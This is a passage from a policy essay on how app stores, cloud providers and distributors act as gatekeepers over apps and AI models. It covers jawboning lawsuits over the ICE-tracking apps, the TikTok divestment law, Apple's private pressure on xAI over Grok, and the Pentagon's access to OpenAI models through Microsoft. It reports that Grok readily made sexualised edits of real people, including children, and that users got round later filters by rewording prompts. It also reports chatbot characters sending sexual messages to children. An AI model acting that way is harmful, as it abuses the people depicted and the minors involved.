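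In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court made it harder to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users said that Biden administration officials had pressured Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, a sufficient personal stake in the outcome to sue. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. To get an order against future pressure, each plaintiff had to show that a particular official would probably cause a particular platform to restrict that plaintiff's speech in the near future. Past restrictions counted as evidence of this only if the plaintiff could trace them to officials. The plaintiffs mostly could not, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials.

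A plaintiff who wants a court order therefore has to prove at least three things: that an official made a threat, that the threat rather than the store's own judgment caused the removal, and that an order against the official would prevent further harm. The second is usually the hardest to prove when the store says it applied its own rules. Those rules are broad enough to justify removing many apps, and the store has usually enforced them before. Its messages with officials are private, and a plaintiff can normally demand them only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case. The store has little reason to help, because admitting that it gave in to a threat would be embarrassing and might anger the official.

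A platform's denial is therefore weak evidence, though courts have differed in how much weight they give it. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sent a letter urging Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments for Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements. Both companies cut it off within days. Visa said it had not felt threatened. Judge Richard Posner gave that denial little weight, asking whether anyone would expect a Visa executive to admit to being afraid of the sheriff. The federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop. The evidence was unusually good because the letter was available and the companies acted almost immediately.

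A developer that gives in early has an even weaker claim. If an AI lab heard that a store was under pressure and changed its chatbot's rules to avoid removal, there would be no removal to trace to anyone. The government could say that the lab harmed itself out of speculative fear, an argument courts have accepted in other settings.

Winning also doesn't guarantee compensation. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, the case went back to a lower appeals court, which held in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages. It found that when she acted, the law had not clearly established that such pressure on a company's business partners was illegal.

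### The ICE lawsuits

The officials who pursued the ICE apps made this problem easier for their opponents by boasting. Calvert (2026) wrote in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, published seven weeks after Aaron sued, that such a lawsuit had been only a matter of time after *Murthy* and *Vullo*. In February 2026, Hodges and Kassandra Rosado filed a second lawsuit, against Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, in a federal court in Illinois. Rosado ran a Facebook group for reporting ICE sightings in Chicago, which Facebook had disabled in October 2025. Neither Facebook nor Apple was a party to the case (Bloomberg Government, *Bondi, Noem Sued for 'Coercing' the Suppression of ICE Videos*, 2026).

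Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for Rosado and Hodges on 17 April, finding that they were likely to win because the officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and had made thinly veiled threats to prosecute the companies (The Washington Times, 2026). The phrase "thinly veiled threats" comes from *Bantam Books*. Bondi and Noem had both publicly taken credit for removals, and Alonso noted that Bondi had linked her demands to Apple's decision. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had lacked this causal link. In August Alonso refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*.

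Alonso's order of 5 May applied only to the government. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) barred officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Apple to keep Eyes Up out of its store or to threaten it for letting the app back in. The government's lawyers had seven days to send the order to Apple and Facebook, including everyone there whom officials had contacted about the removals. Alonso based the order's wording on the *Backpage* order.

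Apple did not have to do anything in response. In *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, Goldman (2026) explained that a court could not force the companies to restore the app or the group, because what they carry is their own editorial choice. He argued that the government had in effect won by keeping both out of use for months. Events have largely supported him. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced in FIRE's *VICTORY* that the government had agreed on 12 November to make the order permanent. Four days after that agreement, the Indianapolis Focal listed Eyes Up as available on the web and in Google's store, but not in Apple's. The government also settled eight days before the deadline for gathering evidence, so whatever its officials wrote to Apple may never become public.

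Aaron has had less success, even though Bondi's announcement named his app. The government argues that he only assumes its criticism led to the removal and has not distinguished the effect of that criticism from Apple's own reasons for moderating its store, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. The government made the same argument about standing in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Aaron answers that Bondi said she had demanded the removal and presented it as Apple complying. He is also suing over threats to prosecute him, which he says made him abandon an Android version and change his travel plans. By mid-November, more than six months after the last brief, the judge had not ruled on whether the case could go ahead.

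On the available facts, Aaron has the stronger argument. The government publicly took credit for the removal, so it can hardly tell a court that it may have played no part. Its best reply is that Bondi exaggerated her influence, as politicians often do, and that Apple would have removed the app after the Dallas shooting anyway. Apple's emails would probably show why it removed the app, but Aaron is unlikely to see them unless the judge lets the case continue.

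These protections apply whichever party is in power. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* complained about a Democratic administration, and Calvert (2026) pointed out that Donald Trump signed an order on his first day back in office condemning the kind of pressure that Bondi and Noem later used. But the Illinois case succeeded because officials revealed what they had done. If an official telephones Apple and says nothing afterwards, a developer may suspect government pressure but has little evidence beyond the date its app was removed.

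### The TikTok law

Congress can avoid the question of informal pressure by passing a law. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 24 April 2024, required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the video app's US business. Lawmakers feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. If ByteDance did not sell by 19 January 2025, the law would bar companies in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating the app.

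The law put the main penalties on the companies TikTok relied on. An app store that offered TikTok, or a hosting company that helped distribute it, faced a fine of up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. People who used TikTok faced no penalty. ByteDance and TikTok faced fines of up to $500 per user, but only if they failed to give users a copy of their data on request.

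At $5,000 per user, a store that unlawfully let one million people update TikTok could have been fined up to $5 billion. TikTok had about 170 million US users. If all of them had updated through one store, the maximum fine would have been $850 billion, roughly nine times Apple's profit in its 2024 financial year. A court could have imposed much less, but a company's lawyers would be unlikely to advise taking that risk for another company's app.

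This design made the law easy to enforce. US authorities could rely on a few large American firms to cut off TikTok to avoid fines, without having to block traffic, pursue individual users or collect money from a Chinese company. An app removed from a store can normally keep operating through its website, as HKmap.live did, but the fines applied to hosting companies too. Having several distributors would not have helped TikTok either, since the law bound all of them.

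Because the statute named TikTok, the company did not have to prove that the government was behind its removal, and it could challenge the law before it took effect. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that keeping the data of 170 million Americans from China was an important enough goal to justify the law. They also found the law suitably limited because it let TikTok continue under a different owner.

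TikTok shut down its US service on the night of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed the app. Trump, who was to take office on 20 January, promised that companies would not be punished for helping to restore the service. TikTok's hosting companies relied on that promise alone when the service returned on 19 January. Apple and Google were more cautious and kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*. People who already had TikTok could keep using it, and Android users could download it from TikTok's website, but iPhone users without the app could not install it.

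### Promises in place of the law

On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed a president to grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only if a sale was well advanced and backed by binding agreements, and Trump did not claim that it was. The law, which the Supreme Court had just upheld, therefore remained in force, and a store that carried TikTok was still violating it.

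A series of letters from the Justice Department persuaded Apple and Google to restore TikTok to their app stores. The government released the letters in July 2025 after a freedom of information request, and *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists ten recipients, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The correspondence is collected in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). On 30 January the department told Apple that it would not enforce the law for conduct up to 5 April. Apple wrote back on 8 February asking for further assurance, and Google emailed to ask for it on 10 February. On 11 February Bondi told both companies that the department was also "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for that period. TikTok was back in their stores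 on 13 February.

Later letters went further. In April, Bondi told Apple that it had "committed no violation of the Act", and that the Justice Department would intervene in court to defend the attorney general's exclusive right to enforce the law. She reasoned that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the law should be read to avoid infringing on them. Her argument is remarkable because Congress had passed the law on national security grounds. If her argument were correct, a president could set aside many other laws in the same way.

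The letters were also hastily written. The 10 March letter to Digital Realty, a data centre company, gave up the government's claims against Amazon, evidently because someone had copied the paragraph from Amazon's letter and forgotten to change the name. To rely on that paragraph, Digital Realty would have needed a court to overlook the mistake.

It is unclear whether the promises would protect the companies from a later administration. The companies could argue that the attorney general has wide power to settle the government's claims, and that it would be unfair to punish them for conduct the Justice Department had told them in writing was legal. Courts have sometimes accepted that kind of defence. But in the February letters, the department gave up claims for weeks that had not yet happened, which looks more like permission to break the law than settlement of a dispute. A future attorney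 general could argue that nobody in the executive branch has the power to give such permission. The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties, which is longer than a presidential term.

Trump extended the delay four times, the last time until 23 January 2026. On 22 January, TikTok's US business passed to a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15%, while ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. Oracle had hosted TikTok throughout, relying on the government's promises, and now became a part-owner. If the sale met the law's terms, stores and hosts could legally carry TikTok from then on, but for the previous year they still have only the government's letters. Whether the sale met those terms could be disputed, because the law ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends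 videos, and the new company licensed that algorithm from ByteDance.

The letters gave the administration influence over the companies even if it never mentioned them. When Bondi demanded the removal of ICEBlock in October 2025, Apple was carrying TikTok under assurances that she had signed, and it needed the administration to keep extending them until a sale went through. No public evidence shows that anyone raised TikTok when discussing ICEBlock, and Apple may not have considered TikTok when it removed the app. But Apple had a reason to stay on good terms with the attorney general, and a developer who sued over the removal would find it very hard to prove that this was why Apple complied.

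## Grok, the app stores and pressure for stricter safeguards

In January 2026 Apple and Google faced complaints that xAI's safeguards were too weak. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes the Grok chatbot and at the time also owned the social network X. Most of the people complaining wanted the company to fix its safeguards, whereas the officials who complained to Apple about HKmap.live and ICEBlock had wanted those apps removed.

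### The images and the complaints

Users of X can ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photos that other people have posted. Around the new year, many asked it to undress the people in the photos, mostly women but sometimes children. Grok readily complied, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites a New York Times article that reported estimates of millions of sexualised images within days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number at about 3 million in 11 days, counting pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes.

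On Friday 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Wyden's office, says that some images showed women being abused, hurt or killed, and that Musk had reportedly reacted to the trend with laugh-cry emojis. Advocacy groups made the same demand.

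The letter had no legal force. Its signers belonged to the minority party and could not prosecute or fine anyone, so a court would probably have treated it as persuasion. They warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads, an argument Apple and Google use against competition lawsuits. The content also differed from ICEBlock's, because US law already banned sexual images of children and, since 2025, has made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of real people without their consent. The government could have acted against much of this material directly, so it did not need the stores to get around the First Amendment.

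Both stores had rules that applied. Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2025) bans sexual deepfakes made without consent and apps that claim to undress people. Google also holds developers responsible for what their AI generates. It exempts apps that merely host AI images, but X did not qualify because it contained Grok. Google threatens "immediate removal" of apps that do not prohibit users from creating child abuse material, though a company could arguably avoid removal by banning the material in its terms, even if it enforced the ban badly.

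Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) were vaguer, prohibiting "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content and overtly sexual material. They also required apps with user posts to filter out objectionable posts. Apple could remove an app "without notice" if people mainly used it for pornography or to objectify real people.

### Apple's private warning

Neither company publicly answered the senators, and X and Grok stayed in both stores. But Apple had sent a reply on 30 January, which NBC News obtained in April. In the reply, as described in The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple said it had found that both apps broke its rules and had asked their developers for a plan to improve moderation. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". Apple then reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had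 largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. Apple rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version after further exchanges.

No comparable letter from Google has become public, so it may have negotiated in private or done nothing.

Removing Grok in January would have given Musk's companies another complaint to use in their lawsuit against Apple, so Apple had a reason to avoid a public fight. The companies had sued in 2025 over Apple's alleged suppression of apps such as Grok, and they moved to drop the case only in September 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*).

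Apple's method also had a technical weakness. Apple reviews new versions of an app and can hold back an update while the old version stays in the store. But Grok makes its images on xAI's servers, where xAI can tighten or loosen a filter without submitting anything to Apple, so Apple could verify only how Grok behaved when Apple tested it.

### Which pressure changed Grok

Several governments acted in the same weeks:

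| January 2026 | Governments and lawmakers | X and xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | | X limits Grok's image tool to paying subscribers |
| 9 | Three US senators write to Apple and Google | |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opens an investigation of X | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation of xAI | X stops Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, and blocks such images in places where they are illegal |
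| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation of X | |

The first restriction came the night before the senators wrote. It still let paying users make the same images, so it did little to meet Apple's rules and was more likely an attempt to quiet the public outcry. The country-by-country blocks were almost certainly a response to governments, because they followed local law, while Apple's content rules apply everywhere.

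Apple's influence is clearest in the separate Grok app. X's 14 January announcement mainly concerned Grok inside X, and Ofcom was investigating X. Apple then cleared X but rejected Grok, which suggests that the earlier changes had left the separate app less well protected. Apple approved Grok only after xAI changed it again. But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok itself, and The Next Web gives no dates for the submissions, so xAI may have made some of these changes to satisfy regulators. The Next Web's claim that Apple's letter explains all the changes goes too far. Apple probably caused the last round of fixes to the Grok app and may have contributed to the earlier ones.

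xAI would probably not have made that last round so soon without the threat, since Musk had been making light of the complaints. Its safety policy became stricter and less independent at the same time. The improvement was also incomplete. NBC found that users could still get around some restrictions by rewording their prompts. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, over Grok's sexualised images, according to Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. Grok was still in both stores in December.

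If Apple had removed the app, xAI could still have offered Grok through its website and on Android phones. A government can block the website too, but only in its own country.

### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

Apple obtained changes within weeks, while two states were still filing their lawsuits ten months later. That speed is a large part of the appeal of using gatekeepers to enforce safety rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving this role to compute providers, which supply computing power for AI. Few companies run data centres with the tens of thousands of specialised chips that the most advanced models need, so a regulator could reach many AI developers through them. Governments already use airlines and banks in this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and banks must keep records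 and act against money laundering.

Under the proposal, providers would have four jobs. They would protect models from theft and attack, record which customers use large amounts of computing power, and verify who those customers are and whether their activities match what they have told regulators. They would also enforce the rules, for example by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by switching off a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

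A provider could do much of this without reading a customer's data. It knows from its bills and basic technical measurements how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can estimate the total computation. It can often also tell whether the customer was training a model or answering users' requests, because the two tasks use the hardware differently. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023, set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would need 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to reach it. A customer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 such chips and would find it hard to hide that use from the provider.

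Heim and colleagues concede that, without access to a customer's code and data, providers cannot yet verify finer details such as what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. Customers might disguise their work, or move it to countries with weaker rules unless many governments adopt the scheme. Foreign governments might distrust American cloud providers that report to Washington. Many leading labs belong to hyperscalers or work closely with them, so a provider could have to police its own business partner.

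The proposal would not have helped much with Grok. A provider tracking chips and hours would have seen that an image generator was busy, but not what the images showed. Apple could find out because users complained and its reviewers could test the app. The proposal also excludes services that offer ready-made models, which would include marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock. It suggests, though, that the same four jobs could be useful there.

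Lawmakers have done little with these ideas. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law Newsom signed a year later, puts its safety duties on AI developers, as the European Union's AI Act does.

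Amazon nonetheless did something close to the enforcer's job when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's directive to Anthropic.

### When a gatekeeper's demand is legitimate

A platform that can make a lab add a safeguard can also make it remove one. Apple's rules offer little protection against this, since Apple relied on the same objectionable-content section against both Grok and ICEBlock.

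Heim and colleagues partly answer this by having the provider mainly enforce public regulation, so that legislators and regulators decide which safeguards a lab needs. This is better than leaving the choice to Apple's reviewers, but a government could later use the same power to make providers insist that labs remove safeguards. Published rules, notice, appeal and equal application would make such power harder to abuse, and the Grok case had some of these features.

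Apple's published rules gave xAI little guidance. They explain where Apple draws the line by quoting a Supreme Court justice, "I'll know it when I see it". A rule that vague lets a store justify acting against an app after an official has contacted it. In October 2026 Apple added AI-made intimate images to its moderation rule and introduced a new rule against apps that hide such functions until after review, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. Google's rules had named sexual deepfakes all along, but Google is not known to have enforced them against Grok.

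xAI received fair notice. Apple told it what was wrong and gave it several chances to comply. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reported that from June, apps without a plan for dealing with content violations could lose their place in the store, much as Apple had warned xAI. The public, however, learned of the warning only three months later, and through a leak. This secrecy did little harm when Apple wanted a stricter filter. But if an official had persuaded Apple to demand a weaker one, the same private exchange would have hidden that too.

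Apple lets developers appeal, but it decides the appeals itself, as AWS does for suspended customers. A lab that thought a demand was improper would have to persuade the company that made it, or sue and wait for a court to rule. An outside body that could rule within days would be a real check, but xAI had no such body to appeal to.

Apple did worst at applying its rules equally. It gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan before removing it, but kept Grok in the store throughout. The senators contrasted the companies' quick removal of apps for reporting immigration raids with their patience toward Grok. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* described a suspicion that the stores go easy on rich developers with many users. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie AI, a Chinese-developed chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual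 messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Apple may have been lenient with Grok because xAI kept submitting fixes, and it may have warned Talkie privately as well. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the two apps were treated differently.

Many smaller apps faced less enforcement than Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported in April that searching for "nudify" in either store still turned up apps that could digitally undress people. In July, San Francisco's attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Some of this was a failure of detection. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) said that in November the research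 group AI Forensics documented 444 connected apps, some of which revealed their deepfake tools only to users who arrived through Facebook or Instagram ads. An app reviewer who opened one of those directly would have seen nothing wrong. Apple has disputed U.S. senators' claim that teenagers can still get such apps from its store, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026).

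A platform could meet all four standards and still weaken safety. It could publish a rule requiring every model it carries to answer any lawful request, give labs notice, hear their appeals and treat them all alike, and the labs would lose their safeguards anyway. To prevent this, platforms would have to set only minimum standards. Apple's demand left xAI free to be stricter than Apple required, while a ban on extra restrictions would deny a cautious lab that choice. Governments can abuse minimum standards too. The Russian government, for example, could describe blocking voting advice as a safeguard. A lab facing that kind of demand would need to be able to appeal to someone outside both the platform and the government.

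## The Pentagon's use of OpenAI models through Microsoft

Apple's demands left xAI free to adopt stricter rules than the store required. That freedom helps a lab only if its rules apply to the people who use its models. In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, but the US Defense Department could get OpenAI's models from Microsoft, which sold them under its own terms.

### The tests in 2023

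Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models to companies through Azure OpenAI Service, part of its Azure cloud. The service had 4,500 customers by May 2023. In June, Microsoft opened it to users of Azure Government, its separate cloud for public agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). Those users included the Defense Department. An official at its Defense Technical Information Center, which gathers and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with the models.

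In March 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson told WIRED that the service became available to the US government that year and was subject to Microsoft's terms of service. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon got access, but said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025.

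WIRED's account is credible because a Pentagon official had announced plans for such experiments on the record almost three years earlier. But it remains unconfirmed which offices ran tests, what they asked the models to do and whether OpenAI knew. The tests probably involved nothing classified, because in June 2023 the models still ran in Microsoft's commercial cloud, and agencies sent queries there from Azure Government. Microsoft later moved the service into the government cloud, but still offered it only "at the unclassified level", according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government*.

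If Microsoft is right about whose terms applied, the arrangement did not circumvent OpenAI's usage policy, although Gizmodo called it an apparent workaround. The policy bound only customers who had agreed to it, and the Pentagon had made its agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI could have complained to Microsoft only if their contract required Microsoft to enforce the ban.

A research centre's tests might not have broken the ban. OpenAI's policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "military and warfare" as an example. This could be read broadly, as excluding every military customer, or narrowly enough to let the centre summarise research papers. In May 2023 OpenAI would not say whether the ban covered a military intelligence agency's use of ChatGPT, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023).

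Microsoft soon proposed a use much closer to combat. At a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023, one of its employees presented possible uses of OpenAI's tools, including having DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, make pictures for training battle management systems. Commanders use this software to follow a battle and direct artillery and air strikes. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) made the slides public the following April. Microsoft said it had pitched the idea but had not begun the work.

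OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no part in the presentation and that its policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would govern any Pentagon use of OpenAI tools through a Microsoft contract. Readers could easily conclude from OpenAI's answer that its prohibitions applied wherever its models ran, but by Microsoft's account, they did not apply when the Pentagon used the models through Microsoft.

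### OpenAI's policy change in January 2024

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy on 10 January 2024 without announcing the change. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change two days later.

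OpenAI first said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It then added that it hoped to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*, an OpenAI vice president also said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company was talking with the government about reducing suicides among veterans and that the ban on developing weapons would stay. The second explanation is more convincing, because OpenAI could have made its policy more readable without deleting one of its clearest prohibitions.

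Two outside experts The Intercept consulted pointed to OpenAI's ties with Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in the lab. Microsoft had a plausible motive for wanting the ban gone, since selling the Pentagon a product whose maker publicly opposed military use was awkward. But no public evidence shows that Microsoft threatened OpenAI or asked for the change, and it had little need to, because it could already make these sales under its own terms. OpenAI needed a looser policy to win military contracts itself, and it most likely changed the rule independently, for its own commercial reasons.

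Microsoft's sales may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. While the ban was in force, OpenAI could not deal with military customers, who could still use its models through Microsoft. The ban therefore lost OpenAI business and achieved less than it appeared to. A distributor can weaken a lab's reasons for keeping a rule this way without mentioning the rule.

The new policy had the same gap. In September 2024 US Africa Command, which directs American military operations in Africa, got approval to buy less than $15 million of Azure services without considering other suppliers. Its justification, which The Intercept obtained and reported on in *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024), listed "OpenAI tools" among the features the command considered essential and mentioned analysing large amounts of data. OpenAI's policy still forbade using its models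 to injure people. But when a reporter asked about the purchase, OpenAI said it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

That answer was probably accurate, and it shows how little a lab may know about such a customer. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher who had done evaluations for OpenAI, told The Intercept that the command seemed unaware of how often these tools make up information. A lab that has tested its own model is well placed to give that warning, but doing so is harder when it has no relationship with the customer.

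### The licence from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI gave up this control in return for money and computing power. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product to pay for it would mean changing its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Microsoft (2019) said the companies' joint computing platform would follow their shared principles on ethics and trust, but did not mention any rules for customers.

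In September 2020, OpenAI gave Microsoft its first licence to a large language model, GPT-3, "for their own products and services" (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive, but OpenAI kept offering GPT-3 through its own API. Both companies could then sell the same model, each under its own contract. The licence is also why Microsoft could treat Azure OpenAI as a Microsoft service rather than an OpenAI service it hosted.

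The companies have revised the arrangement several times. The main terms come from announcements by Microsoft (2025), OpenAI (2025) and, for the revision of 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026):

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | To 2030 | Exclusive; extended to 2032 | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may offer its API | Azure only | Azure only, until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Any cloud |
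| US national security customers | No exception announced | API on any cloud | API on any cloud, like everyone else |
| Revenue share | Each company pays the other | Continues until the panel confirms AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

AGI roughly means AI that matches human experts across many fields. The contract's end date was hard to predict because it was tied to AGI, and the April 2026 revision removed that uncertainty from the payments.

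The October 2025 agreement gave OpenAI its first announced choice of cloud for military and intelligence customers. Previously, an agency could buy access from OpenAI directly, but the model had to run on Azure. The agreement also let OpenAI offer products other than its API on any cloud, and it ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, which had let Microsoft match rival offers to supply OpenAI with computing power.

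When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement stressing how much of their exclusivity remained. They said Azure was still the only host for stateless APIs, which treat each request separately and keep no memory of earlier ones, and would process such requests even if a customer reached OpenAI's models through Amazon. Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped this restriction. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models and, in exchange, no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling them.

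None of the announced revisions gave OpenAI control over Microsoft's customers. The October 2025 agreement came closest to including a safety condition, extending Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say who would set these guardrails or whether they would restrict what customers could do. Their announcements only summarise the contracts, which may contain undisclosed limits. But Microsoft has twice said that its own terms govern these customers, and OpenAI is not known to have accused it of breaking the licence.

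OpenAI would also struggle to cut off one of Microsoft's customers by technical means. OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights include the models' weights (the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves) and the code for running them. Microsoft can therefore answer customers' requests without involving OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, could get its models withdrawn from Bedrock by asking AWS. OpenAI may have a similar right to ask Microsoft, but neither company has announced one.

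With more distributors, OpenAI can sell to an agency under its own terms on whichever cloud the agency prefers. But an agency that finds those terms too strict can buy from Microsoft, whose licence runs until 2032. Microsoft no longer shares the revenue from such sales, so OpenAI has less reason to welcome them than it used to. OpenAI could try to win those customers for itself, and the easiest way might be to offer terms at least as loose as Microsoft's.

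OpenAI has some bargaining power if it wants to renegotiate. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. But OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so it cannot easily threaten to leave. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI at that time, and would probably want something in return for giving a supplier a veto over its government sales.

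### Three ways to write the contract

A lab can prevent this gap when it first signs with a distributor. Suppose an army unit buys a model through a cloud provider and uses it to choose artillery targets. The lab's policy forbids this, but the provider's policy does not. The outcome depends on which terms the unit has accepted:

| Terms the customer accepts | Has the unit broken a rule? | Who can detect it | Who can stop it |
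| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The distributor's alone | No | The distributor can see the use if it keeps records, but has no breach to look for | The distributor, if it chooses to |
| The lab's, which the distributor passes on | Yes | The distributor; the lab only if it receives data | The distributor; the lab only if it can order a suspension |
| Both companies' | Yes | The distributor; the lab as far as the terms allow | The distributor, and the lab if its contract gives it that power |

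Microsoft's account of Azure OpenAI is consistent with an arrangement in which only the distributor's terms apply to customers. This has advantages for a government buyer, which deals with one company and one set of rules. The distributor may also understand the buyer's work better than the lab does, since firms such as Microsoft have long served the military. However, the lab's ban has no effect on these customers unless the distributor has a similar one.

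Even breaches of the distributor's own rules can be hard to find. Microsoft's June 2023 launch post, *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*, recommended that agencies apply to change the service's content filters and data logging. If Microsoft approved a request to turn off logging, it stored neither the customer's prompts nor the model's answers. This was a sensible way to keep sensitive government text out of a commercial cloud, but it left Microsoft with no stored conversations to check if it later suspected misuse. Its main opportunity to prevent misuse was the application, in which customers had to state how they would use the models.

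A lab can instead require the distributor to put the lab's policy into every customer's contract. The artillery unit would then be in breach, and the distributor would have grounds to suspend it. But the distributor might lose the sale by enforcing another company's rule against its own customer. To make the rule effective, the lab would need the distributor to report suspected breaches and suspend customers at the lab's request. The lab would also need some way to check, such as access to flagged conversations, because the distributor might not look for breaches.

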